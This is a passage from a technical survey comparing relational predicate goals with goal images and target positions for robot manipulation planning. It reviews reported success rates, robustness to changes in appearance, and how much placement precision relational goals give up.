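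The robot carries out the plan if its predicted probability of success is high enough, such as above 90%. This threshold is harder to meet for goals with more relations, since a goal with ten relations needs a probability of about 99% for each. If none of the language model's proposals meets the threshold, the system searches all possible sequences of actions up to a fixed length. Planning time grew exponentially with the length of the task when the system relied on this search alone, but only linearly when it used the language model's proposals.

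Two changes made longer predictions more reliable. The model predicts how each action changes the scene instead of predicting the whole new state. After each step, it also moves each object's points by the predicted change in pose and re-encodes the resulting point cloud. Without the second change, the predicted relations became much less accurate over long plans.

Predicted poses were therefore useful for planning several actions, although adding them to the training in RD-GNN had brought no benefit for single actions. Over several actions, the model has to keep track of where objects are, because the relations alone don't determine what will fit. For example, On(cup 1, shelf) is true whether the cup is at the front or the back of the shelf.

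On a real robot, with ten trials per task, *Points2Plans* solved over 85% of tasks, while a version that predicted whole new states solved 50%. Both had relational goals, so the difference is due to better predictions, not a better goal format.

### Relations as a reward

An agent can also learn to achieve relations without predicting the results of its actions. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions, receives rewards and gradually improves its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. If predicates supply the reward, nobody has to write a separate reward function for each goal.

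*Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation* (Akakzia, Colas and colleagues, 2020) describes DECSTR, an agent that learns to arrange three blocks with a simulated arm. It represents each arrangement with nine yes-or-no predicates. Three of them, one for each pair of blocks, are true when the pair is close together. The other six are true when one block is above another, with two for each pair because the order matters. The predicates allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations, but only 35 are physically possible. Eight of these leave all the blocks on the table, since each of the three pairs can be close together or apart.

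DECSTR sets itself one of these arrangements as a goal and receives a reward only if all nine values match. Such a goal specifies every relation, so it is stricter than a partial goal such as above(red, green), which doesn't restrict the blue block. DECSTR handles partial goals by turning an instruction into a set of complete arrangements. On average, 16.7 arrangements were compatible with an instruction and a starting scene.

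When a goal allows several arrangements, an agent that fails to reach one can try another. DECSTR followed 89% of instructions on the first attempt and 99% within five. An agent that took the instruction itself as its goal, without first converting it into predicates, followed 76%, did not improve with more attempts, and never learned to stack blocks.

The yes-or-no reward causes the same difficulty in learning as in planning, because an untrained agent almost never builds a tower by chance. DECSTR therefore uses hindsight relabelling, which lets it learn from failed attempts to build one.

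It also chooses its goals by a curriculum, which starts with easy arrangements and moves on to harder ones. The agent sorts the arrangements into five groups by when it first came across them, and picks a goal from group i with probability

Pᵢ = (1 − Cᵢ)|LPᵢ| / Σⱼ (1 − Cⱼ)|LPⱼ|,

where C is its recent success rate and LP the change in that rate. A group gets little practice if the agent has already mastered it (C near 1) or is making no progress on it (LP near 0). If the agent starts to forget a group, LP becomes negative, but its absolute value is large, so the group gets more practice again.

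After an initial period, 30% of DECSTR's training episodes start with a tower already built, and half start with a block in the gripper. Learning was significantly worse without these starting conditions or without the curriculum.

### Relations compared with positions

Akakzia and colleagues also trained an agent whose goals were target coordinates for the three blocks. It reached a 95% success rate after about 708,000 episodes, whereas DECSTR, which used relational goals, needed 1,238,000. However, the agent with position goals received a reward for each correctly placed block, while DECSTR received a reward only when it got everything right. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the goal format from the effect of partial credit.

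Once trained, DECSTR moved the blocks about 26 cm less in total than the other agent and finished 13 time steps sooner, because it could use any arrangement with the right relations. If two blocks already stood close together, it could leave them there, while the other agent had to carry them to their assigned spots.

Akakzia and Sigaud (2022), in *Learning Object-Centered Autotelic Behaviors with Graph Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison with five blocks. They gave partial credit by rewarding agents with position goals for each block in its place, and agents with relational goals for each block whose relations were all correct. They tried several networks, which differed in how they combined information about the blocks.

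| Network | Success with relational goals | Success with position goals |
|---|---|---|
| Puts all the input into one list | No useful learning | No useful learning |
| Updates each block separately | About 25% | About 50% |
| Compares pairs of blocks | About 75% | About 30% |
| Compares pairs, then updates each block | About 75% | About 75% |

The best agents of each kind levelled off at about the same success rate, but on different tests. The relational test covered 11 kinds of arrangement, including pyramids and groups of nearby blocks, while the position test covered only five, from no tower to a tower of five blocks. The similar success rates therefore don't show that the agents were equally capable. The clearer result is that relational goals worked with a simpler network, which makes sense because a relation such as above(red, green) concerns only one pair of blocks.

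The agents trained with position goals also needed two aids that the relational agents did not. They followed a curriculum based on their own learning progress, and a fifth of their episodes began with blocks already stacked. Without the stacks, success levelled off at about 50% instead of 75%. Without the curriculum, learning became unstable, and the agents forgot how to build towers they had already learned to build.

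This advantage may not come from the relations alone, since DECSTR had relational goals and still benefited from both kinds of help. The 2022 agents used different networks and, unlike DECSTR, received partial credit. Either change could have made the help unnecessary.

Partial credit also had a drawback. The relational agents succeeded in at least 65% of trials on every kind of arrangement except towers of four and five blocks. Akakzia and Sigaud attribute this failure to the order of construction. An agent could get its first reward quickly by putting the top block on the one below it, and then lift the pair onto the next block. This works for a tower of three, but for a tower of four the agent would have to lift three stacked blocks at once, which the gripper can't do.

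Agents with position goals did build some towers of five. One likely reason is that their partial credit favours building from the bottom. The target for the top block is a point high above the table, and the block can't stay there until the others are underneath. The relation above(A, B) holds even when B is on the table, so an agent with relation goals can get credit for it before the lower blocks are in place.

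Neither experiment included goal images. All the agents read the blocks' positions directly from the simulator, so lighting, shadows and hidden objects could not affect them. Like a goal image, a target position requires objects to be in particular places, but it has none of the image's irrelevant detail. The results are therefore evidence about target positions and relations, and only indirect evidence about goal images.

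### Finding subgoals

If partial credit leads an agent to build in the wrong order, subgoals can impose a better one. GANGSTR, described in *Help Me Explore* (Akakzia, Serris and colleagues, 2022), finds its own subgoals. It also works with five blocks, and describes the relations among them with 30 yes-or-no values. About 70,000 combinations of these values are physically possible.

As it practises, GANGSTR builds a map of these arrangements. Each node is an arrangement, and each arrow carries an estimate of how often the agent succeeds in getting from one arrangement to the next. To reach a distant goal, the agent looks for a route through the map and treats each node on the way as a subgoal. It estimates a route's reliability by multiplying the success rates along it. Three steps that each succeed 90% of the time give 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, so that route is better than a direct attempt that succeeds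 half the time.

During training, the agent chooses among the five shortest routes, which also improves its estimates of their success. In tests, it takes the route with the highest estimated success.

Without restrictions, the map could grow to more than 500,000 arrows, and each would have too few attempts for a reliable estimate. GANGSTR therefore records only steps that move a single block. This excludes lifting part of a tower, the habit that made the agents fail in the comparison above. GANGSTR also pools attempts that differ only in which block is which. Five blocks can swap roles in 120 ways, so each estimate can draw on up to 120 times as many attempts, which makes its margin of error up to about 11 times smaller (√120).

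GANGSTR learned to build towers of five blocks with help from a simulated partner. The partner had a complete map of the possible arrangements and suggested goals just beyond those the agent already knew, so we can't attribute the agent's success to the subgoals alone.

Mapping complete arrangements also becomes impractical as scenes grow. Describing a complete arrangement of ten blocks would take 135 yes-or-no values, 45 for "close" and 90 for "above", even if the user cared about only one of them. Goals that specify only some relations, like those in Ståhlberg and Geffner's experiments, avoid this problem.

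## Do relational goals make agents ignore irrelevant detail?

A relational goal leaves out irrelevant detail by definition. An agent that plans towards such a goal can still fail when the lighting changes or somebody moves an unrelated object, because the agent has to judge the relation from images and predict how its actions will change the scene.

*RoboCat* (2023), which describes a robot controller that uses goal images, notes that an image may include information irrelevant to the goal, such as lighting and the positions of distractors. *RT-Sketch* (2024) proposes hand-drawn sketches as goals, partly because a sketch leaves out most visual distractors. Few experiments directly test whether relational goals do better.

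### Goal, checker and predictor

A judgement about a scene is invariant if it stays the same when only nuisance detail changes. Suppose o and o′ are images of the same table by daylight and by lamplight. A predicate checker C is invariant to this change if

C(o) = C(o′).

The predicate on(cup, plate) by definition depends only on the state of the cup and the plate, so a change in lighting doesn't affect whether it is true. But the checker that tests the predicate uses only the image, so its output may change with the lighting.

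During planning, the agent applies the checker to scenes that it has predicted. If F is the predictor and a is a sequence of actions, invariance requires

C(F(o, a)) = C(F(o′, a)) for every a.

Even a perfect checker can't guarantee that an agent ignores irrelevant detail, because the agent's predictions may still depend on it. A predictor trained on daylight images may wrongly predict by lamplight that the cup will slip out of the gripper, and the checker will then correctly find that the predicted cup is not on the plate. Such errors are harmless as long as the best plan still gets the highest score.

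A test has to measure how often the agent succeeds as well as how much its success changes when irrelevant details change, because a checker that always outputs "no" is invariant to everything, including whether the cup is on the plate.

With a goal image, irrelevant detail can affect planning through the current image, the prediction and the goal image. A relational goal removes only the last of these. This still helps if the goal image is a photograph the user took in the morning and the robot lays the table in the evening, because the robot can't make the evening light match the photograph.

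### What can change while the task stays the same?

Changing the background colour doesn't change the relations among objects, but it can greatly reduce a planner's success. *stable-worldmodel-v1* (2026), which presents software for testing world models, reports that DINO-WM succeeded in 94% of Push-T trials based on expert recordings. Success fell to 10% with a new background colour and to 18% to 20% with other parts of the scene recoloured. But it was also low, at 12%, when the goals came from random movements, so the new colours may not explain the whole drop. The later *stable-worldmodel* (2026) tested three world models and found that even mild visual changes sharply reduced success for most of them.

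Training on varied backgrounds can prevent much of the loss in success that new backgrounds cause, without a new goal format. When Toso and colleagues randomly changed the backgrounds in 40% of DINO-WM's training data for the maze task, the model's average relative loss of success over five new backgrounds fell from 21.5% to 7.8%.

Moving the camera changes nearly every pixel in the image but not whether the cup is on the plate. It can, however, change relations that depend on viewpoint, such as left_of(spoon, cup).

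The positions of other objects don't affect on(cup, plate) either, whereas a goal image shows the spoon in a particular place unless a filter such as ConfigWM's removes it. But the agent shouldn't ignore other objects entirely. If the glass stands between the cup and the plate, the same arm movement has a different result, and a good predictor's output should reflect that. The invariance condition for F is therefore too strict when a change alters the results of the robot's actions.

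If the user replaces a white cup with a blue one, on(cup, plate) still describes the goal, but a goal image showing the white cup no longer does. The system must still recognise the blue object as the cup. Adding more objects doesn't change the relation between the cup and the plate, but a second cup makes it unclear which one the goal refers to.

Stating a goal in words adds another irrelevant detail, the wording. *RT-Sketch* lists new phrasing and unfamiliar objects among the changes that cause trouble for agents with language goals. Predicates from a fixed list avoid the phrasing problem, but a person or a program still has to translate the user's request into them.

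### Planning with questions about the future

Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic World Models*, built a world model that answers questions about the future instead of predicting images. Given the current camera image, a planned sequence of actions and a question such as "Is the red star touching the blue cube?", it predicts what the answer will be after those actions. It is a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters and an added layer that converts robot actions into a form the model can process alongside words.

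A task consists of questions Qᵢ, desired answers Aᵢ* and weights Wᵢ. The score of an action sequence a from the current image S is

V(S, a) = Σᵢ Wᵢ · p(Aᵢ* | S, a, Qᵢ),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the desired answer. For pushing two blocks together, the question of whether they are touching has a weight of 0.8, and the question of whether they are closer together has a weight of 0.2.

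Suppose one plan has a 10% chance of making the blocks touch and a 90% chance of bringing them closer. It scores 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.26. A second plan, with chances of 15% and 30%, scores 0.18. The planner chooses the first plan because it is much more likely to bring the blocks closer, even though the second is slightly more likely to make them touch. The question about distance gives the planner some of the guidance that a yes-or-no relation lacks.

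The model also scores each plan at intermediate points and adds up the scores, which favours plans that reach the desired outcome early. In the main experiments, it answered the questions after 8 actions and again after 16.

These questions guide the planner, but they don't always define success. For stacking, the score gives a weight of 0.6 to one cube being on the other and 0.4 to the robot grasping the upper cube. But the success test requires a gap between the upper cube and the gripper, so a state that satisfies both questions fails the test.

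Berg and colleagues generated the training questions from recorded simulations. For each image, they sampled four intervals of up to 20 steps. A program looked up the true positions of the objects at the end of each interval and produced questions and answers in several wordings. The model learned by minimising

L = −log p(A | S, a, Q),

where A is the correct answer. They also balanced the data, since eight blocks give 28 possible pairs to ask about, and most pairs don't touch.

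The answers come from the objects' true positions, so a shadow can't make one wrong, and the model has little reason to predict how the background will look. Training on these answers doesn't teach the model to cope with unfamiliar backgrounds. For that, Berg and colleagues relied on the vision-language model's earlier training. Outside a simulator, a program can't look up the true positions. When the researchers had a Gemini model answer from images instead, it was right 87% to 92% of the time, so some visual errors would enter the training data.

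### Results with new colours and backgrounds

For the harder tasks, the planner started with actions from a base policy, which had learned each task from 300 demonstrations. It then adjusted the actions by gradient ascent on V. The comparison system used a video model to predict the future scene. Each single-task success rate comes from 50 trials.

| Task | Base policy | Video model | Question-answering model |
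|---|---|---|---|
| Five pushing tasks, familiar scenes (average) | 14% | 45% | 82% |
| Three stacking tasks, familiar scenes (average) | 45% | 47% | 76% |
| Push blue star to red cube, new colour combinations | 54% | 66% | 86% |
| Push yellow moon to purple cube, new colour combinations | 54% | 56% | 78% |
| Stack red on green, new background | 62% | 28% | 72% |
| Stack blue on yellow, new background | 50% | 50% | 70% |

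The question-answering model has the highest success rate in every row, but the results with new backgrounds are less certain than they look. For red on green, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 84%, and the base policy's from about 49% to 76%. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two systems perform equally well, so it is better to estimate the difference directly. The question-answering model's advantage over the base policy was 10 points for red on green (−8 to 28, assuming independent trials) and 20 points for blue on yellow (about 1 to 39, under the same assumption). Pooling both tasks gives an advantage of 15 points over the base policy (2 to 28) and 32 points over the video model (19 to 45).

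Invariance to the background depends on how much success changes when the background does, not on how high success is with the new one. Only one stacking task, blue on yellow, appears with both backgrounds. With the new background, the question-answering model's success fell from 82% to 70%, the base policy's fell from 52% to 50%, and the video model's stayed at 50%. The 12-point drop could be chance with 50 trials, but these results don't suggest that the question-answering model was the least affected.

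In the stacking environment, the accuracy of its answers fell from 96.9% with familiar backgrounds to 88.2% with new ones, even though the questions and the relations they asked about had not changed. The share of wrong answers almost quadrupled. Rewording the questions mattered less. On three pushing tasks, average success was 83% with familiar wordings and 80% with new ones.

The video model did not have goal images. It generated a future frame, the question-answering model answered the same questions about that frame without any further actions, and the planner used those answers as its score. The comparison is therefore about what a world model should predict, not how the user should state the goal. Even as a test of prediction, it isn't perfectly controlled, because the video system searched with 10 rounds of 16 samples instead of gradient ascent.

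### Scoring futures against a sentence

*Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents GWM, a system whose planner compares predicted futures with a written instruction. GWM uses an existing model that finds videos to match a text. The model's encoder turns a video into a latent state, and its readout turns either a latent state or a text into a unit vector. Videos and texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions.

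Li and colleagues left this model unchanged and trained only a predictor. It takes the current image and rendered pictures of the arm at its planned positions, and outputs the latent state of the future video. For a candidate plan a and an instruction ℓ, the score is

score(a, ℓ) = z(a) · z(ℓ),

the cosine of the angle between the vector for the predicted video and the vector for the instruction. The planner carries out the plan with the highest score. This ranks plans but sets no threshold for success, so GWM is not a predicate checker that can report whether the cup is on the plate.

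One simulated test had four cubes and three printed pictures in each scene. An instruction might ask the robot to put a cube on the picture that answers a multiplication problem. The 288 test tasks used new pictures, cube colours and descriptions, but the same 12 arm motions as in training. GWM solved 92% of the training tasks and 87% of the test tasks. Ten systems that turn images and instructions directly into actions, trained on the same demonstrations, averaged 90% on the training tasks and 22% on the test tasks. All of these systems had language goals, so the goal format can't account for the difference.

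Changes to GWM suggest that its test success depends on both the predictor and the readout. When Li and colleagues gave the predictor the actions as numbers instead of pictures, test success fell to 24%. When the predictor produced only the final vector instead of the detailed latent state, GWM solved 61% of test tasks, although it still solved 92% of training tasks. They also bypassed the predictor and scored videos of what would really happen. The planner then solved 93% of test tasks with the 8-billion-parameter video-text model, but only 33% with a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family.

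Camera position also affected the results. In a realistic simulation with 14 instructions, GWM succeeded in all 70 trials from one camera position and in 65 from the opposite side. All five failures were on an instruction to pick up the yellow object, a banana that looked small and shadowed from that side. Averaging the scores from both cameras corrected the error.

GWM's only comparison with goal images used the same simulation. V-JEPA 2-AC received an image of the final scene and chose from the same sets of 16 candidate movements, but succeeded in only 25 of 70 trials. The two systems also had different encoders, predictors and ways of representing actions. V-JEPA 2-AC received one image per task, whereas its developers had used three for picking up and placing an object.

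V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in all 15 trials with the bowl and all 10 with the green bin, but in none with the banana, the cube or the red bin. An agent that always chose the bowl or the green bin, whatever the goal image showed, would have got the same results. The 70 trials used only five different targets, so they provide much less evidence than 70 independent trials would. The goal images came from the same scene as the trials, so the comparison doesn't test whether either system ignores changes in light or background.

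### Sentences and images with the same world model

The closest test of goal format is in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It used the same world model and planner in identical simulated scenes, where a disk pushes small objects to coloured zones. The goal was either an image of the finished scene or a sentence such as "The red object is at the green zone".

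Strohm and colleagues had to fix LeWorldModel's encoder, which left out too much, before they could compare goals. The model succeeded in 0.3% of trials because its encodings contained almost no information about where the disk and the objects were. Actions changed so little of each frame that the model lost little accuracy by leaving these positions out. Doubling the size of the objects didn't help, but lighter objects and a larger, faster disk, which made more of the frame respond to actions, raised success to as much as 53%. Adding a training task, inferring the robot's action from the encodings before and after it, raised success from 0.3% to 35%.

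With the repaired model, they also divided each pushing task into three stages and divided the simpler task of moving the disk to a zone into two stages. The planner received an image or a sentence for each stage.

| Goal | Move the disk to a zone | Medium pushing tasks | Hard pushing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One final image | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| One final sentence | 84% | 4% | 4% |
| One image per stage | 99% | 62% | 55% |
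| One sentence per stage | 82% | 25% | 25% |

Images did better than sentences whenever the number of stages was the same. For pushing, dividing the task into stages mattered at least as much as the format, since three sentences did about as well as one final image.

This only partly tests relational goals, though. Many scenes satisfy "The red object is at the green zone", but a small network converted the sentence into a single target encoding, and the planner minimised the latent distance to it. The agent therefore couldn't choose among the states that satisfied the relation. The goal image, by contrast, came from the simulator and showed an exact solution in the same scene.

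The sentence-driven agent ignored one irrelevant detail, the usual position of the named zone. Strohm and colleagues swapped that zone with another, so that the wrong zone lay where the target usually did. The disk still ended closer to the named zone in all 300 episodes, and the number of successes hardly changed (253 before the swap, 252 after). Unfamiliar nouns caused more trouble. When the three-sentence version used them, success fell from 25% to 9% on medium pushing tasks and to 6% on hard ones. The comparison of sentences with images kept the light, background and camera the same, so it did not test whether either kind of goal helps an agent ignore changes in them.

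*Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) reports a large advantage for a language-driven planner over planners given a final goal image. In a two-room navigation task, the language-driven planner always succeeded, while two of the image-driven planners never did at the three longest distances. But the language-driven planner predicted five intermediate subgoals from each instruction, and it failed when it predicted only one. When the same world model received perfect images of the intermediate steps, it did equally well in this task and better on the longest routes in a grid world. The advantage therefore seems to come from the subgoals rather than from language. Some of the instructions specified coordinates, which makes them closer to target positions than to relations.

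By contrast, *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) reports that agents with visual goals did better than agents with text alone on sequences of one to five tasks. Among generated goal images, how well an image followed the instruction predicted success, but its photorealism did not. An agent with a goal image can evidently ignore some irrelevant detail.

### An experiment that would settle the question

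None of these studies gives one agent the same tasks as relations and as goal images, and then changes the appearance of the scene.

| Study | Goals compared | Same world model and planner? | Change in appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues | None, all planning used questions | No | Backgrounds and block colours |
| Li and colleagues, simulation with V-JEPA 2-AC | Sentences and images | No | None |
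| Strohm and colleagues | Sentences and images | Yes | Swapped zones, for sentences only |
| Barbeau and colleagues, perfect subgoals | Subgoals from sentences and from images | Yes | None |
| Toso and colleagues | None, all goals were images | No | Backgrounds and moving distractors |

Tests on real robots have the same gap. *Mask World Model* (2026) covers four tasks with new tablecloths, different lighting and recoloured objects, but it compares three whole control systems rather than goal formats.

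A suitable experiment would give one world model and planner either on(cup, plate) or a photograph of the cup on the plate. Both versions would attempt the same tasks with a familiar appearance and with a changed one. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) already pairs conditions in this way, with the same 50 starts and goals under clean and degraded camera images. If R and I are the success rates with relations and images, the quantity of interest is

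D = (I_familiar − I_changed) − (R_familiar − R_changed).

For example, if success with images falls from 85% in familiar scenes to 50% in changed ones, and success with relations falls from 80% to 70%, D is 35 − 10 = 25 points in favour of relations. Comparing only the changed scenes would give 20 points, but that figure mixes robustness with how well each version worked in familiar scenes. Both versions also need reasonable success in familiar scenes, because an agent that starts at 5% can't lose more than 5 points.

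Fifty tasks would be too few for a precise answer. With success rates near 70% and independent trials, the 95% margin of error for D would be about 25 points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 320 tasks per condition. Using the same tasks in every condition could lower this number if tasks that are difficult in one condition tend to be difficult in the others.

The goal photograph should show the familiar scene in some trials and the changed scene in others. If a photograph of the changed scene restores success, the mismatch between the goal image and the current scene caused the failure. If it doesn't, the cause is probably the encoder or the predictor. Some trials should also replace the predictor with the simulator's true future images, as Li and colleagues did. If relational goals still have an advantage in those trials, it would come from how the agent scores scenes, not from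 how well it predicts them.

A further version should start with the photograph but convert it to on(cup, plate) before planning, much as STRIPS-WM reads its learned predicates from a goal image. If this version is as robust as the one that receives the relation directly, users could keep giving goals as photographs without having to specify the relations themselves.

In every version, someone who doesn't know which goal the robot received should judge whether the cup is on the plate, so that the test favours neither format.

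## How much exact placement does a relational goal give up?

The goal on(cup, plate) doesn't specify where on the plate the cup stands or which way its handle points. These details may be a large part of the task for someone laying a table for guests, though they hardly matter when clearing a worktop.

### Counting the placements

Suppose the plate is a flat disk with a radius of 12 cm, and the cup's base has a radius of 4 cm. The cup stands wholly on the plate if its centre is within 12 − 4 = 8 cm of the plate's centre. A user who wants an exact spot might accept an error of 1 cm. The ratio of the two areas is

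π · 8² / (π · 1²) = 64 = 2⁶.

The relation allows 64 times as much area as the exact goal, so it gives 6 fewer bits of information about position. Those bits are the answers to six yes-or-no questions that each halve the remaining area. If the exact goal also requires the handle to point within 15 degrees of a given direction, it allows only 30 of the 360 degrees. That multiplies the difference by 12, for a total factor of 768, or 9.6 bits.

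These numbers depend on how exact the alternative really is.

| Tolerance of the exact goal | Factor for position | Factor with the handle within 15 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 64 (6 bits) | 768 (9.6 bits) |
| 2 cm | 16 (4 bits) | 192 (7.6 bits) |
| 4 cm | 4 (2 bits) | 48 (5.6 bits) |

Several of the goal-image tests described earlier allowed 4 cm of error. Compared with those tests, the relational goal gives up only 2 bits of information about position, less than the 3.6 bits it gives up about the handle.

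The relation doesn't fix the plate's position either. On a table of 100 by 60 cm, the plate's centre can be anywhere in an area of 76 by 36 cm, about 870 times the area a 1 cm tolerance allows. This matters little in practice, because a robot that doesn't need to move the plate will usually leave it where it is.

### Where the freedom helps

If the goal image shows the cup on the left half of the plate and a teapot blocks the gripper from that half, the robot has to move the teapot first. With the goal on(cup, plate), it can put the cup on the right half instead. Zeng and colleagues' robot used this flexibility when it sampled free positions and chose one its arm could reach.

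A wide goal set also tolerates larger placement errors. Suppose the arm aims at the centre of the plate, with an error whose standard deviation is 1.5 cm in each direction. It lands within 1 cm of the centre about 20% of the time, since 1 − e^(−1/4.5) ≈ 0.20, but within 8 cm practically always.

### Where it ruins the result

Objects can satisfy a relational goal without being arranged as the user wanted. A fork can satisfy left_of(fork, plate) while lying half a metre from the plate and pointing at the diner. Six glasses that each stand next to the previous one can form a ring when the user wanted a row.

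A plug is in a socket only if the two line up almost perfectly, so the user loses no precision by stating this goal as a relation. The robot still has to find that alignment, and a yes-or-no relation scores a near miss the same as any other failure. Some insertion goals are also ambiguous. A marker can be in a mug with its cap up or down, and the user may want only one of these.

The first object's placement also limits where the next one can go. Suppose a second cup of the same size must also stand wholly on the plate. With the first cup exactly in the centre, the second fits only if it touches both the first cup and the plate's edge, which leaves no margin for error. With the first cup 4 cm off centre, the second can use 31% of the area it would have had on an empty plate, and with the first cup at the edge, 61%. The relation on(cup 1, plate) holds in all three cases, so the planner has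 to consider both placements together, as with the two cups on the shelf. An exact goal can do worse than the relation, because a photograph of one centred cup specifies the placement that leaves the least room for the second.

### Experiments on position and orientation

*Open6DOR* (Ding, Geng and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of 2,447 simulated tabletop tasks, such as placing a mug in front of another object with the mug's handle pointing left. A system receives the instruction and one colour-and-depth image, and outputs the target position and rotation as numbers.

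The benchmark scores positions against a range that people annotated as acceptable for each task, and rotations have hand-annotated ranges too. For "left", a predicted position passes if its coordinate along one axis is smaller than the reference object's. A high position score therefore shows that a system understood the relation, but not how far the object is from where a person would have put it.

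Simulating physics can narrow down the possible rotations. Open6DOR-GPT, the benchmark's own method, reconstructs the object as a 3D model and drops 3,600 copies of it in a simulator, each in a random orientation. It sorts the resting poses into a few groups and has the vision-language model GPT-4V choose among pictures of them. On tasks that involved only rotation, GPT-4V was right 9.2% of the time without this help, 38.0% with it, and 43.7% after a second, finer round of choices. But stability alone isn't enough to identify the right rotation. In *Dream2Real* (2023), where a robot had to stand a fallen bottle on a shelf, a version that relied only on physical checks rarely picked the upright pose. And when a cup already stands upright, physics doesn't determine which way its handle should point.

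*SoFar* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the benchmark and trained a network to find named directions on an object, such as the "handle" direction of a cup. In *Text-Guided 6D Object Pose Rearrangement via Closed-Loop VLM Agents* (Baik, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model checks rendered views of the scene against the instruction. If they don't match, it proposes a shift and a turn about one axis, and the program moves the virtual object and renders the scene again for the model to check. The table gives results for tasks that specify both position and rotation.

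| System | Position | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open6DOR-GPT, original benchmark | 78.0% | 52.1% | 40.6% |
| SoFar, as Qi and colleagues report it | 92.7% | 52.7% | 48.7% |
| SoFar, as Baik and colleagues ran it | 94.7% | 28.0% | 26.3% |
| The self-correcting system | 91.0% | 51.1% | 46.4% |

In every row the last figure is close to the product of the other two, as it would be if the two kinds of error were independent. More accurate positioning can't improve these systems much further, because about half of the rotations are wrong.

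The self-correcting system has a large lead over SoFar only in the rerun, and SoFar's own published result is slightly better than the newer system's. In *RoboStream*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran SoFar with a different vision-language model and got 48.4% for both, which supports SoFar's published figure. Their own system, which uses SoFar's orientation network, reached 52.2%. Stronger models may have improved on this since, but progress between 2024 and early 2026 was mainly in position.

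Instructions like "handle to the left" were the hardest kind in the rotation-only tasks. SoFar got 42.2% of them right, compared with 68.6% for shape-based instructions such as "upright". The self-correcting system got 50.1% and 63.3%, respectively.

Qi and colleagues tested their largest orientation network on 128 objects. The network found the named direction to within 45 degrees for 81% of them, within 15 degrees for 73% and within 5 degrees for 66%. So most of the errors at the 15-degree tolerance (19 of the 27 percentage points) were off by more than 45 degrees. In these cases the network had picked the wrong part or side of the object, and few of them would count as correct under a looser tolerance.

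Accuracy fell further when a simulated arm carried out the self-correcting system's predictions on a sample of tasks. The arm got both position and rotation right in 14.1% of the trials that required both. A goal as loose as "left of" can easily be true before the robot has done anything, and the developers noticed that some of the benchmark's starting scenes already satisfied the instruction. So they counted a trial as a failure if the robot missed its grasp and nothing moved. OpenVLA, which turns images and instructions directly into actions, scored 5.5% on position in this test and 47.6% in Qi and colleagues' earlier one. The two tests used differently trained versions of OpenVLA, so the new rule may explain only part of the gap.

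### Does a goal image fix the placement?

A goal image can specify placement only as finely as its resolution allows, and an ordinary photograph records depth less precisely than sideways position. Suppose a camera stands 1 m from a cup, and moving the cup 1 cm sideways shifts it by 2 pixels in the image. If the cup is 10 cm off the camera's line of sight, moving it 1 cm further from the camera shifts it by only about 0.2 pixels. A second view or a depth sensor helps. The second view seems to matter less for coarse relations. When Baik and colleagues restricted their system's judgement to one view, position success fell from 85.6% to 81.7% of 180 tasks, a difference of seven tasks that could be chance.

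The third limit is the success test, and it can outweigh the other two. *Embodied Scene Rearrangement Planning* (ESRP; Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which a simulated robot moves furniture until a room matches a goal image. The image is a 128 by 128 pixel top-down view without perspective, so depth is not a problem. If the image spans 6.4 m, each pixel covers 5 cm.

The test is much coarser than that. It compares the rectangle that a piece of furniture occupies on the floor with the rectangle it should occupy, and divides the area they share by the area they cover together. The piece counts as in place if the result exceeds 0.3. For a piece of width w that is out by a distance s along that width, the condition is

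(w − s) / (w + s) > 0.3, or s < 0.54w.

A chair 60 cm wide can be 32 cm out of place and still pass the test. A 2-metre sofa can be more than a metre out lengthways, which could leave it across a doorway. A square chair can also pass while facing the wall, because turning it round doesn't change its rectangle. The goal image shows which way the chair should face, but the test doesn't check this. A relation such as facing(chair, desk) would be stricter on this point.

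Even so, the three agents that had only the goal image and the robot's own camera completed just 18% to 20% of the rooms. In 61% to 67% of all trials, the robot grasped something but didn't finish the room, and Chen and colleagues conclude that precise placement is the main bottleneck. It's doubtful that precision was the problem, because the agents mostly failed to bring the furniture any closer to its targets. On average, it ended 98% to 102% as far away as it had started. A planner that knew every object's exact position cut the distance to 69% of its starting value and completed 30% of the rooms, but none of those with four to six pieces to move. No agent in the benchmark had relational goals, so the results don't show which format works better.

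There is still a good case for using a picture when the layout is complicated, because one image shows which objects to move and where each belongs, while a written description grows longer and more ambiguous with every object. The user has to make the picture, though. Chen and colleagues suggest scanning the room with a phone, moving the furniture in the resulting model and rendering it from above. RoboStream also gave the robot pictures of finished block towers, which it describes as hard to capture fully in text. It used written instructions for short tasks and for tasks that involved hidden objects or restoring an earlier arrangement. It did not test the same tasks with both pictures and written instructions.

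### Adding numbers to the relations

A user who wants more precision can keep the relation and add measurements to it:

- on(cup, plate)
- distance(centre of cup, centre of plate) ≤ 1 cm
- angle(handle, diner's right) ≤ 15 degrees
- upright(cup)

The last line is necessary because specifying one direction doesn't fully determine an object's orientation. For example, a cup whose handle points right can still be upside down.

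These numerical predicates recover the 9.6 bits, and unlike room coordinates, they move with the plate. But they make the checker more sensitive to measurement error. If a camera misjudges distances by up to 5 mm, the error could reverse the checker's answer for any placement within 5 mm of the boundary. Those placements make up only 12% of the acceptable area under the plain relation, but 75% under the 1 cm tolerance. Blur, poor light and a shifted camera therefore matter more as the tolerance shrinks, and the goal loses some of the robustness to irrelevant detail that made relations attractive.

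The user also has to supply the numbers, and few people know whether they want their cups within 1 cm or 2 cm. If the user can say "centred" instead, a programmer has to choose the number. Dividing the plate into named regions also avoids measurements, but an object can then land between two regions, as happened with STRIPS-WM.

### Learning where things usually go

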